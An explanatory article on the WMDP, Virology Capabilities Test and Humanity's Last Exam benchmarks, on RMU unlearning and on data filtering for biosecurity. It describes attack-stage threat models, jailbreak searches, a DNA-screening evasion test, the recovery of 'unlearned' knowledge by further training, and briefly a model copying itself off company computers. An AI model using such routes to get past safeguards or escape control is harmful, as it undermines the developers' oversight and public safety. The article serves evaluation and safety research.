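# WMDP, Humanity's Last Exam and the Virology Capabilities Test: how they work and how well they track danger

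## What the three tests are and why they were built

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), the Virology Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam are three sets of questions for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, helped build all three and released them with its partners in 2024 and 2025. WMDP tests knowledge close to what a person would need to make a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. The virology test covers how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Humanity's Last Exam tests academic knowledge at the limit of human expertise, in subjects from mathematics to classics. The makers wanted the scores to inform policy, but policymakers mostly want to know whether a model is dangerous, and a score is only indirect evidence of that.

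A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with agreed answers that researchers use to compare models. In the simplest kind, each question has four options, and researchers check whether the letter the model rates as most probable matches the official answer. The score, or accuracy, is the share of questions the model gets right. Random guessing gets about 25% right, so a score of 27% is almost no evidence of ability. When the answer is a number or a short phrase, guessing almost never works, but someone has to decide whether "0.5" and "one half" count as the same answer, and researchers often use a second language model for this. Some benchmarks also have a human baseline, the score that experts get on the same questions.

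### Who built them

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022 and directs it. The center studies large-scale risks from AI, trains researchers and argues publicly for safety standards. Scale AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2016, supplies data and software that businesses and government agencies use to build and evaluate AI systems. SecureBio, which the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt co-founded, works to prevent pandemics, including deliberate ones. Its main projects, according to the careers site 80,000 Hours, are early warning of outbreaks through genetic sequencing, free software for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and a team called AIxBio that measures what AI systems could contribute to a biological catastrophe.

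The center and Scale AI brought together the more than twenty universities, consultants and companies behind WMDP, whose authors included SecureBio staff. SecureBio's AIxBio team led the work on the virology test, with researchers from the center. Part of the funding came from the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers set up, reports in *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* that it supported the test through the AI Safety Fund. The center and Scale AI also created Humanity's Last Exam, with questions from nearly 1,000 outside contributors.

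All three organizations have a stake in the subject. The center campaigns on AI risk, Scale AI sells evaluation, and SecureBio now tests new models for their developers before release. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on a model that OpenAI released in November 2026, SecureBio still used the virology test, along with an updated version that is harder to pass by shortcuts.

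### The tests in brief

WMDP dates from March 2024. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*. Anyone can download the questions. They also serve as a target for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

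The Virology Capabilities Test followed in April 2025, with 322 questions on practical laboratory work, many with an image. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with doctorates wrote and checked the questions, aiming for ones that a web search would not answer. The set in current use may be smaller, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a newer language model, lists 279 questions, 172 of which require images.

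*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 3,000 questions when it was released on January 23, 2025. The makers later cut the public set to 2,500 and kept a further set private. The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), covers more than a hundred subjects, and 41% of the questions are in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest require a short exact answer. About 14% need an image as well as text.

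### What prompted them

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It called for work on whether AI could help people develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, and it required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, then asked for outside advice. Esvelt, Anjali Gopal and Jeyapragasan responded for SecureBio, and their recommendations included rigorous evaluation of models before deployment. Esvelt and Gopal also co-wrote the WMDP paper, which opens by citing the order. WMDP was the only one of the three tests to come out while the order was in force. President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, three days before Humanity's Last Exam came out.

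Some developers were already testing their models for weapons risk in 2023, but Li and colleagues objected that the tests were narrow and private. A developer might test whether a model could help with one route to a biological weapon from beginning to end, or whether it could hack well enough to copy itself out of the company's computers. A model that fails on a few such routes may still be useful on others. Because the tests were private, outside researchers could not use them to compare models or work on lowering their scores.

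That second complaint mattered because the existing safeguards were weak. Developers trained models to refuse harmful requests, but people kept finding "jailbreaks", wordings that get past the refusal. Li and colleagues wanted to remove the hazardous knowledge from the model so that even a successful jailbreak couldn't expose it. To do that, researchers needed a public measure of how much of the knowledge remained.

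Private tests can include truly dangerous material and cover a whole task from start to finish, which a public multiple-choice test cannot do. WMDP was proposed as a test that would be broad, cheap to run and open to everyone. Those were reasonable goals in early 2024, but meeting them would not by itself make WMDP a replacement for private tests.

SecureBio had a different complaint, that most biology benchmarks resembled written exams, while much of laboratory work consists of looking at an ambiguous result and deciding what to do next. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* traces that skill to lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than textbooks. This is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people gain by doing and rarely write down. It is also dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that can explain why a virus culture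 keeps dying helps both a vaccine researcher and someone who intends harm.

Humanity's Last Exam was built because older exams had become too easy. The best known was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test that Hendrycks and colleagues presented at a conference in 2021. Its subjects include college biology, virology and computer security. By the time of the new exam, leading models scored above 90% on it. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer separates them. One model might get 91% and a much better one only 94%. Saturation can happen fast. Hendrycks recalled in Scale AI's announcement that the best model scored under 10% on MATH, a set of competition problems he released in 2021, and that scores passed 90% three years later.

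Humanity's Last Exam is not about weapons, and its rules bar questions about weapons of mass destruction, so its link to danger is looser than that of the other two tests. The *Nature* paper presents the exam as a common reference point for scientists and policymakers discussing the pace of AI, its possible risks and what governments should do.

### Why a public test needs a proxy

The most direct test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon would consist of questions about how to build one, but the answer key would be a manual. Publishing it would spare attackers the research, and keeping it secret would mean returning to private testing.

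Li and colleagues therefore used a proxy, which is a stand-in for something that cannot be measured safely or directly. They wanted to measure hazardous knowledge, meaning knowledge that would help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Their scale runs from general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do, to instructions for weapons, which they left out of the test. The questions cover knowledge between these ends that leads up to hazardous knowledge, borders on it or forms a component of it. They assume that the more a model knows of this material, the more hazardous knowledge it has.

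According to Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use. A model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. Similarly, a bank that can't let people try to open its vault might test them on how locks work. Someone who fails badly probably can't open the vault, but someone with full marks may only have read about locks.

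A low score is reassuring only if the test covers the right knowledge and the model's answers reflect all the relevant knowledge it has. Both assumptions are less safe when researchers use the score as a target. If they alter a model until its WMDP score falls, the model may still contain the hazardous knowledge. The score may therefore be a less reliable proxy for models altered to lower it than for ordinary models.

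The virology test is also a proxy. Its questions deal with real laboratory methods but leave out explicitly hazardous material, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the score as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Humanity's Last Exam is at best a distant proxy for danger. A model that does well on it is probably good at science in general, which probably makes it more useful to everyone, including attackers.

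### From a score to harm

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers, mainly about how benchmark scores connect to real-world risk. When a person misuses a model, five steps connect the two.

1. **The model knows the answer.** It can produce the right information when nothing holds it back.
2. **It gives the knowledge to a user.** Here safeguards come in: refusals, filters and access rules that stop a model from giving help it could give.
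3. **The user can act on it.** The user has to understand the advice, notice when it is wrong and have the hands to carry it out.
4. **The other obstacles to an attack fall.** An attacker needs materials, equipment, money and time, and must avoid attention while getting them.
5. **Harm follows.** The weapon has to work when someone uses it, and the defenses against it have to fail.

All three tests measure what a model knows. WMDP covers knowledge closely related to weapons, while Humanity's Last Exam covers academic knowledge and excludes weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test targets the knowledge that beginners tend to get stuck without in the lab. That makes it closer to a test of whether a user could act on the model's answers, though it involves no users or lab work.

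The help a model gives users can fall far short of what it is capable of giving. For its report on GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio tested several variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards. In an exercise on getting around the checks that companies run on synthetic DNA orders, an early variant with OpenAI's biology filters switched off refused 2.1% of the requests, and the variants with full safeguards refused all of them. SecureBio excludes refused questions from its knowledge scores, so the scores measure what the model can do, not the help an ordinary user would get. Safeguards also block honest users. Turner, a data scientist who has worked in and around biodefense for about 15 years, tried to have AI agents check the facts in his review. Nearly every model he tried refused at some point, and he went back to proofreading it himself.

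Whether a user can act on the advice is a question of uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with AI than with other resources such as web search. Measuring uplift requires human participants and, for biology, a laboratory, so even a good set of questions cannot measure it.

The remaining obstacles vary by field. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* points to access to dangerous pathogens and to the hands-on skill that people can begin to acquire only once they have that access. In chemistry, Li and colleagues note, an attacker has to do without large suppliers and usually without a proper laboratory. SecureBio's other projects work on screening DNA orders, which adds an obstacle, and on early detection, which limits the harm.

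An attack has to get through every step, so the chances multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first four steps has an even chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. Then one attempt in sixteen gets through all four. If a better model guarantees the first step, getting the knowledge, and changes nothing else, the figure rises to one in eight. The danger doubles, but most attempts still fail. After that, an even better model could raise the risk only by helping with later steps or by leading more people to try. Li and colleagues were worried about more frequent attempts, among other things.

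In practice, a model that is better at troubleshooting probably makes its user more capable, and may also help them get past some of the other obstacles. In cybersecurity the user's skill can matter even less, because a model working as an agent can run programs, react to the results and carry out parts of an attack itself.

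## How the WMDP questions were written and scored

For each field, Li and colleagues drew up a threat model, which described the stages of an attack and where a language model could help. Academics and technical consultants then wrote questions that an attacker might run into at those stages. Time described the group as more than 20 experts in biosecurity, chemical weapons and cybersecurity. The writers drew many of the biology questions from open-access research papers. At least two experts from different organizations checked the quality of every question, and the questions went through further reviews for anything too dangerous to publish. The budget was more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question.

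Of the 3,668 questions in the current set, 1,987 are on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. More than half are on cybersecurity, so a single overall score would mostly reflect that field. Li and colleagues report the three fields separately.

The first release had 4,157 questions, 489 (about 13%) more than the 3,668 in the revised version. Li and colleagues do not explain the drop in their paper. The questions they withheld as too sensitive can't account for it, since they had already removed those when they announced the benchmark. The change matters mainly for comparing results, because two of the experiments in the revised paper still use the first release, and their scores are not strictly comparable with scores on the revised version.

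### The biology chain

Li and colleagues say AI could add to the biological threat by giving more people access to existing threats, or by making new ones possible through new knowledge or faster computer modeling. They focused on agents that spread from person to person and could cause a pandemic, because they expected most of the new risk to come from advances in synthetic biology that make such agents easier to obtain or modify. Fewer questions cover lethal agents that don't spread this way, such as anthrax.

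WMDP's threat model for biology begins with ideation, in which the attacker plans an attack and chooses an agent. The attacker then repeats four stages, design, build, test and learn, until the agent is ready for release. Design means finding the blueprint, for example a DNA sequence. Build covers the protocols, reagents and equipment needed to make the agent. In the test stage the attacker measures the agent's properties, and in the learn stage uses the results to revise the design. Ordinary biotechnology follows the same process for different purposes. For example, a company that wants a yeast that tolerates more alcohol designs a strain, builds it, tests it and tries again.

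The questions cover the chain unevenly. Three topics cover ideation: the history of biological weapons and bioterrorism, published research on making existing pathogens more dangerous, and viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. The last two account for 461 questions, more than a third of the biology set. Viral vectors are a dual-use topic because gene therapy depends on them. Li and colleagues included them because they thought wide public access to the details had little value and could do harm.

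The build stage includes questions on reconstructing viruses from genetic material, and 135 questions on "expanding access", which means getting around the controls on obtaining pathogens. Questions about laboratory measurements of viruses cover testing and learning. Li and colleagues list no topic specifically for design. They also added nothing on releasing a pandemic agent beyond what the historical questions contain, because they considered the subject too sensitive. A high biology score is therefore weak evidence about design or release.

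### Cyberattacks and chemical weapons

The cybersecurity model has four stages. In reconnaissance, the attacker gathers information about the target. In weaponization, the attacker finds a weakness in the target's software and writes an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. In exploitation, the attacker uses that program to get into the target's machine. Post-exploitation covers what the attacker does afterwards, such as keeping control of the machine unnoticed.

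Weaponization accounts for 1,242 of the 1,987 questions. Exploitation has 272, post-exploitation 182 and reconnaissance 20, and another 271 test background knowledge. Li and colleagues focused on weaponization because it is often the hardest part of an attack and can take skilled people years when the target is valuable, but once someone has packaged an exploit into a ready-made tool, much less skilled people can use it. They also expected language models to be especially helpful at this stage, because models with large memories and access to tools are good at working through masses of unstructured data.

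Because of this emphasis, the test partly measures something closer to skill than to knowledge. Many weaponization questions give the model material such as a piece of source code, the low-level instructions a processor runs, or a captured packet of network traffic, and the model has to work out what it does, whereas many biology questions test whether it knows a fact. A model could have read a great deal about hacking and still do badly on these weaponization questions.

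The chemistry set covers explosives as well as chemical weapons. The stages in its threat model are obtaining starting materials, making the compound, purifying and checking it, moving it undetected, and using it. The largest group, with 127 questions, tests general knowledge of the materials and their properties. Another 78 questions cover making the compounds, 65 cover deployment, 19 cover purification and 15 cover avoiding detection. In the smallest group, one more right answer raises the score by more than six percentage points, so only the score for the whole chemistry set is of much use.

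### Questions near the danger

The WMDP hazard scale has three levels: green for general knowledge, yellow for what the test covers, and red for what its makers removed. In cybersecurity, the green example is that ransomware is a type of malware, and the red example is the ability to attack power grids. Yellow topics include expert-level virology and reverse engineering, which means figuring out how a program works without its original source code.

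A yellow question can relate to red knowledge in three ways. It can be about a precursor, something a person learns or does first. For example, research on making known pathogens more dangerous is a precursor to developing new ones. It can be about a neighbor, a topic close to the sensitive one. In chemistry, questions on a single topic such as synthesis range from harmless to very hazardous, and Li and colleagues collected questions near the boundary. Finally, it can be about a component of something dangerous. A cyberweapon needs a way to spread, a trigger and a payload that does the damage, and someone who doesn't understand these parts will struggle to build one.

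Precursors and components provide better evidence than neighbors, because an attacker often can't do without them. If the hazardous item is a soufflé, beating egg whites is a component, and a cook who can't do it will probably fail. Omelettes are a neighbor. Someone who knows nothing about omelettes probably can't make a soufflé either, but only because people tend to learn both from the same books and teachers. A neighbor is useful evidence only if the two kinds of knowledge go together, and that could stop being true if someone changes a model so that it loses one of them.

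The makers also favored offensive knowledge over defensive knowledge because WMDP's second use is as a target for unlearning. If the questions covered biosafety procedures, a researcher who lowered a model's score would also remove knowledge that keeps laboratories safe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in cybersecurity, because most of it serves both attackers and defenders.

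### Removing sensitive questions

The safety review had three stages. First, experts in each field flagged any question they considered sensitive, using their own views of the risks and no common standard, and the team immediately dropped every flagged question. Second, two more experts judged each question in biology and chemistry, the fields that had raised most of the concerns. Third, outside lawyers helped the team check the questions against two US export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations, which cover many dual-use items. Both apply to technical information as well as equipment.

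Li and colleagues accept that the benchmark might still inadvertently guide someone planning an attack. A reader can learn from the list of topics what the experts consider important, even if no single question is dangerous. The public set has been available since 2024, and nobody can withdraw it now.

The screening also makes the test a weaker measure, because each time the reviewers removed a question for being too close to a weapon, the remaining set moved a little further from what the makers wanted to measure. Li and colleagues defend the build-stage topics by arguing that a low-skilled person can readily find most of the material in ordinary online sources. That is a good reason to think publishing the questions did little harm, but it also means that a model that answers them correctly may give its user little more than a web search would. The team kept 122 of the withheld biology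 questions as a private set to check whether scores on the public questions correlate with knowledge of more sensitive material.

### From an answer to a score

Suppose a question asks which gas yeast gives off when it ferments sugar, and the options are (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) helium. The researcher gives the model a prompt that starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about biology, then lists the question and its options, and ends with "Answer:". The prompt contains no solved examples, a setup known as zero-shot.

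A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researcher compares only the probabilities of the four letters and takes the highest as the model's answer. Suppose the model gives B 30%, C 10%, and A and D 5% each. The remaining 50% is spread across everything else it might write, including the opening words of a refusal. The researcher still records the answer as B and marks it correct.

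Under this rule, refusal training has less effect on the score than it would in a conversation, because the model cannot write a refusal. That suits a test of knowledge, but a lucky guess to which the model assigns a 30% probability earns the same credit as a confident correct answer at 99%.

The model also has to choose a letter immediately, without working through the problem first, which is probably a bigger handicap on a question about a page of code than on one about yeast. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and a developer who lets them is running a somewhat different test from the one in the 2024 paper.

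Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. To limit this, Li and colleagues used a standard program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, to test the models they could download. They ran GPT-4 by hand with the same prompt.

### Correcting for guessing

Because blind guessing gets about 25%, the useful part of the scale runs from 25 to 100. A simple formula stretches that part to run from 0 to 100. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, getting a quarter of those right. Its accuracy is then

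accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

Solving for *k*, with both figures in percent, gives

*k* = (accuracy − 25) / 75 × 100

Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone can download, scored 63.7% on the biology questions. Subtracting 25 and dividing by 75 gives 51.6%. By this estimate, Zephyr knew the answers to about half the questions and guessed correctly on another 12%.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, which is often false. A model that can rule out two wrong options on every question but can't choose between the other two would score about 50%. The correction turns that into 33%, even though the model knows none of the answers for certain. The corrected score is best read as distance from chance, and only loosely as the share of answers the model knows. A raw score below 25% becomes negative, which may be due to bad luck or to something steering the model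 toward wrong answers.

The reported size of a reduction in a model's knowledge depends heavily on the scale used. When Anthropic trained models on data from which it had filtered harmful material, accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 points, or about 9% of the original score. Anthropic reported a 33% reduction because it measured accuracy above the 25% expected from chance, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Both figures are correct. The larger one better describes how much of the measured knowledge was removed, but a reader who sees only "33%" might not realize that the model had done little better than chance to begin with.

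### The scores in 2024

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and three models whose weights anyone could download, including Mixtral-8x7B from the French company Mistral and Yi-34B from the Chinese company 01.AI. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, followed in brackets by the figure corrected for guessing.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
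|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 (51.6) | 44.0 (25.3) | 45.8 (27.7) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 (66.4) | 52.0 (36.0) | 55.2 (40.3) |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 (67.1) | 49.7 (32.9) | 58.6 (44.8) |
| GPT-4 | 82.2 (76.3) | 55.3 (40.4) | 64.7 (52.9) |

All four models are long out of date, but GPT-4 could already answer most of the biology questions in early 2024, and free models were not far behind. All four did best in biology and worst in cybersecurity. Nobody put the three sets of questions on a common scale of difficulty, so this gap doesn't show that the models were more dangerous in biology. The cybersecurity questions may be harder, or harder to answer without working through the code. Li and colleagues give no human scores, so it is also unclear whether a working virologist would score above or below 82%.

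Small differences in the table may be due to chance. Treating the questions as a random sample from a larger pool gives GPT-4 a margin of error of about 2 points either way in biology and cybersecurity, and almost 5 in chemistry, which has far fewer questions. Yi-34B leads Mixtral-8x7B in chemistry by 3.4 points, or 14 questions, and that lead could easily shrink or disappear on a new set of questions.

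Li and colleagues concluded that the high scores suggested the presence of hazardous knowledge, but they did not call the models dangerous, in keeping with their own rule for reading high scores. They proposed using WMDP as a first screen. A model that scored above some threshold would go on to a fuller evaluation, in which, for instance, biosecurity experts would try to get dangerous help from it. Such a screen takes little effort to run and can tolerate false alarms. But it saves work only while some models still score below the threshold, and GPT-4 had already scored 82% in biology by 2024, which left little room for a higher threshold.

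### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

Attackers may mostly fail because they can't get the materials and equipment. If so, a model's knowledge hardly matters, and the biology test would be a poor measure of danger even if every question were perfect. Li and colleagues gave three replies to this objection.

They argued first that equipment may not remain an obstacle, because laboratory automation, companies that do experiments to order, and community laboratories for amateurs could all make it easier to get. This forecast is plausible, but in making it they concede that equipment may be the main obstacle for now.

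Their second reply was that knowledge can remove material obstacles. Someone who knows the weak points in the screening of DNA orders has a better chance of obtaining DNA they shouldn't have. This is the strongest of the three replies because it applies today and doesn't depend on how fast laboratories change. However, the topic closest to this reply, expanding access, makes up only about a tenth of the biology questions, so a model could improve a lot on that topic while its biology score barely moved.

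The third reply is that if knowledge leads an attacker to a more dangerous agent, the expected harm rises even when the chance of success stays the same. If the agent would kill twice as many people, for example, the expected number of deaths doubles. But a more dangerous agent may well be harder to make and handle, and if that halved the chance of success, the expected number of deaths would be no greater than before.

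The replies give good reasons to test knowledge. But how much a given rise in the score adds to the risk depends on what else is stopping the attacker, which multiple-choice questions don't measure.

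## How RMU removes hazardous knowledge, and what it leaves behind

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for lowering a model's score on the benchmark. RMU trains a finished model a little further so that it fails on hazardous text but works much as before on everything else.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU trains the model to change these activations, whereas most training methods target the words it produces. Li and colleagues found that when the activations on hazardous text become very large in an early layer, the later layers have trouble processing them, and the model can no longer answer properly.

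### The algorithm

RMU needs a forget set, with examples of what to remove, and a retain set, with examples of what to keep. The forget set for biology consists of papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. For cybersecurity, the team searched the code-sharing site GitHub, had Mixtral-8x7B rate each passage from 0 to 10 for technical detail about attacks, and kept only those rated 9 or higher. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

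Li and colleagues kept the WMDP questions out of the training because they wanted to remove a whole area of knowledge, not just the answers to a test. In biology, however, the forget set includes the papers the experts used to write their questions, which makes it somewhat easier for RMU to remove the specific facts on the test.

Training then goes as follows.

1. Copy the model and freeze the copy, to keep a record of how the original processes any text.
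2. Pick a random direction, *u*. This is a list of positive numbers, as long as one token's activations, with a total length of 1. It stays the same throughout.
3. Give the model some hazardous text and measure how far its activations at a chosen layer are from *c* × *u*, where the number *c* sets how large they should become. The average squared distance is the forget loss.
4. Give the model and the frozen copy some ordinary text and measure how far apart their activations are at the same layer. This average squared distance is the retain loss.
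5. Combine the two into a total, and adjust the model slightly to make the total smaller. Then repeat with new text.

The total is

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets how much weight the ordinary text gets.

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. It sets *u* to (0.6, 0.8) and uses *c* = 6.5 and α = 1200, the values Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B. The target for hazardous text is then 6.5 × *u* = (3.9, 5.2). A hazardous token with activations (1, 0) misses the target by 2.9 on the first number and 5.2 on the second, so the forget loss is 2.9² + 5.2² = 8.41 + 27.04 = 35.45. If training has also moved an ordinary token from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), the retain loss is 0.1² = 0.01, which is 12 when multiplied by α. The total loss is 35.45 + 12 = 47.45.

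If a further adjustment moved the hazardous token to (2, 2), much closer to the target, but also moved the ordinary token to (1.2, 0), the forget loss would fall to 1.9² + 3.2² = 13.85, while the weighted retain loss would rise to 1200 × 0.04 = 48. The total of 61.85 would be higher than before, so training avoids the adjustment. Because α is so large, training favors changes that barely affect ordinary text.

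Li and colleagues measure both losses at a single layer, layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 in Yi-34B. To save memory, they change only that layer and the two before it, and only the parts of those layers they expected to encode knowledge. This takes a few hundred updates. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, they alternate between the two fields. The best values of *c* and α varied a lot between models (for Yi-34B they were 300 and 350), so anyone applying RMU to a new model has to search for good settings.

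The retain set is Wikipedia text because RMU worked better when the retain and forget sets were clearly different. The team also collected texts close to the forget set, such as general biology papers, which cover the knowledge most at risk. But training on closely related text tended to reteach the model what the forget loss was removing.

The first release of WMDP came with an earlier version of the method, called CUT, which pushed the activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to make the model process the text as a novice would. When the team tested which parts of CUT mattered, they found that only the size of the activations mattered, not the direction. RMU therefore uses a random direction, which is simpler and performs as well. This means that RMU makes the early layers produce activations that the rest of the model can't use, rather than making the model resemble a person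 who never studied virology.

### What happened to the scores

The table gives percentages for WMDP and for MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. MT-Bench measures how well a model holds a conversation, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 10. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are other unlearning methods.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 44.0 | 7.33 | 58.1 |
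| Zephyr-7B with LLMU | 59.5 | 39.5 | 1.00 | 44.7 |
| Zephyr-7B with SCRUB | 43.8 | 39.3 | 1.43 | 51.2 |
| Zephyr-7B with SSD | 50.2 | 35.0 | 5.48 | 40.7 |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 7.10 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 49.7 | 7.65 | 72.6 |
| Yi-34B with RMU | 30.7 | 29.0 | 7.59 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 52.0 | 8.30 | 68.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B with RMU | 34.0 | 30.8 | 8.17 | 67.1 |

After RMU, Zephyr-7B's biology score, corrected for guessing, fell from about 52% to 8%, and its cybersecurity score from about 25% to 4%. The model lost one point on MMLU. Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B showed the same pattern, losing at most two points on MMLU.

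The other methods did much worse. LLMU lowered the biology score by four points and the MMLU score by thirteen, and the resulting model could no longer hold a conversation. SCRUB removed more hazardous knowledge, but its conversation score was nearly as bad. The comparison somewhat favors RMU, because SCRUB and SSD were developed for image classification and the team had to adapt them. SCRUB also tends to fail when the researcher lacks most of the training examples behind the unwanted knowledge, as was the case here.

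Researchers still compare new unlearning methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a newer method that left two models with lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU did. Both models still scored lower on MMLU than before unlearning.

### The cost to neighboring subjects

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a model can lose one of them entirely and its average will barely move. RMU had roughly this effect. Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what blind guessing would get, and its computer security score fell from 65.0% to 45.0%. Yi-34B's computer security score fell further, from 84% to 46%.

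Scores fell much less in subjects a little further from the hazardous topics. Zephyr-7B dropped from 68.1% to 63.2% in college biology, and from 50% to 49% in college computer science. So RMU preserves most general biology, but it removes introductory virology along with the dual-use kind, and a nursing student asking how viruses reproduce would get worse answers too.

Li and colleagues attribute this damage to the retain set. Its Wikipedia articles help preserve general knowledge, but contain little that distinguishes harmless virology from hazardous virology. Texts closer to that boundary would distinguish them better, but using those texts brought back the unwanted knowledge. The team published its unused biology and computing texts in the hope that later methods could make better use of them.

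*The WMDP Benchmark* leaves chemistry out of its unlearning experiments. It says the chemistry questions are useful for measurement, but that it is unclear whether removing the knowledge would justify the harm to the model's general abilities. Given what happened to virology, that caution seems right. The largest group of chemistry questions is about the general properties of materials, and a model that lost this knowledge would probably be of little use to an ordinary chemist.

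The chemistry scores did serve as a check on the other experiments. After RMU for biology and cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B still scored 45.8% in chemistry and Yi-34B fell from 58.6% to 55.4%, so RMU had not simply made the models worse at science. But all three models also kept whatever hazardous chemical knowledge they had.

### Removed or hidden

When Li and colleagues announced WMDP, they said that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from a model altogether, whereas refusal training only suppresses it. The claimed difference is like that between burning a library book and taking its card out of the catalogue. Readers who rely on the catalogue can't find the book either way, but in the second case it is still on the shelf.

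The WMDP paper gives three pieces of evidence that RMU removes hazardous knowledge. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the right answer directly from a model's activations, did only slightly better than chance at every layer of the unlearned model. An automated search for jailbreaks against Yi-34B succeeded on the original model within 50 steps, but the unlearned model was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. Finally, Zephyr-7B's accuracy on biology questions withheld from the public test was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU, so the effect reached beyond the published test.

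The last result is good evidence that the effect spreads to related knowledge, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone. The jailbreak experiment used only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. The probes are less informative than they look because RMU scrambles the activations in the early layers. Every later layer then receives scrambled input, so a probe there would probably find nothing even if the later layers still stored all the facts.

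Li and colleagues themselves wrote that RMU, because it changes only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is built, and then trained the result further on the cybersecurity forget set, its cybersecurity score came back. Other researchers have since recovered removed knowledge from unlearned models, according to the survey of earlier work in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026).

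How much this matters depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own computers can apply unlearning just before it serves the model, even after a customer has trained a custom version. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can train the model further, and RMU offers little protection. A low WMDP score after RMU is therefore much stronger evidence about what people can get from the model as it is than about what they could get after training it further.

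### Filtering the training data

If knowledge is so hard to remove, a developer could instead filter the training data, taking out the unwanted documents before training begins. Filtering is expensive to study because every comparison requires training at least two models from scratch.

The main public test in biology is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter had two stages. First, a language model compiled a list of telltale terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and a search flagged every document containing at least two of those terms. This flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents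 and restore the harmless ones.

The strict version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search flagged. The milder version used the classifier only in the last part of training, which has a higher share of scientific text, so it removed about 5% of the documents there, compared with 9% for the strict version. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP biology questions that they had revised to make guessing harder. In one format, where the model never sees the four options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability outside biology. The best methods for altering finished models do about as well on these measures, but the filtered models were harder to teach the knowledge again. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300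 million tokens of related biology text, over ten times as much as models with the older protections could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, one of those older protections, but not the effect of filtering.

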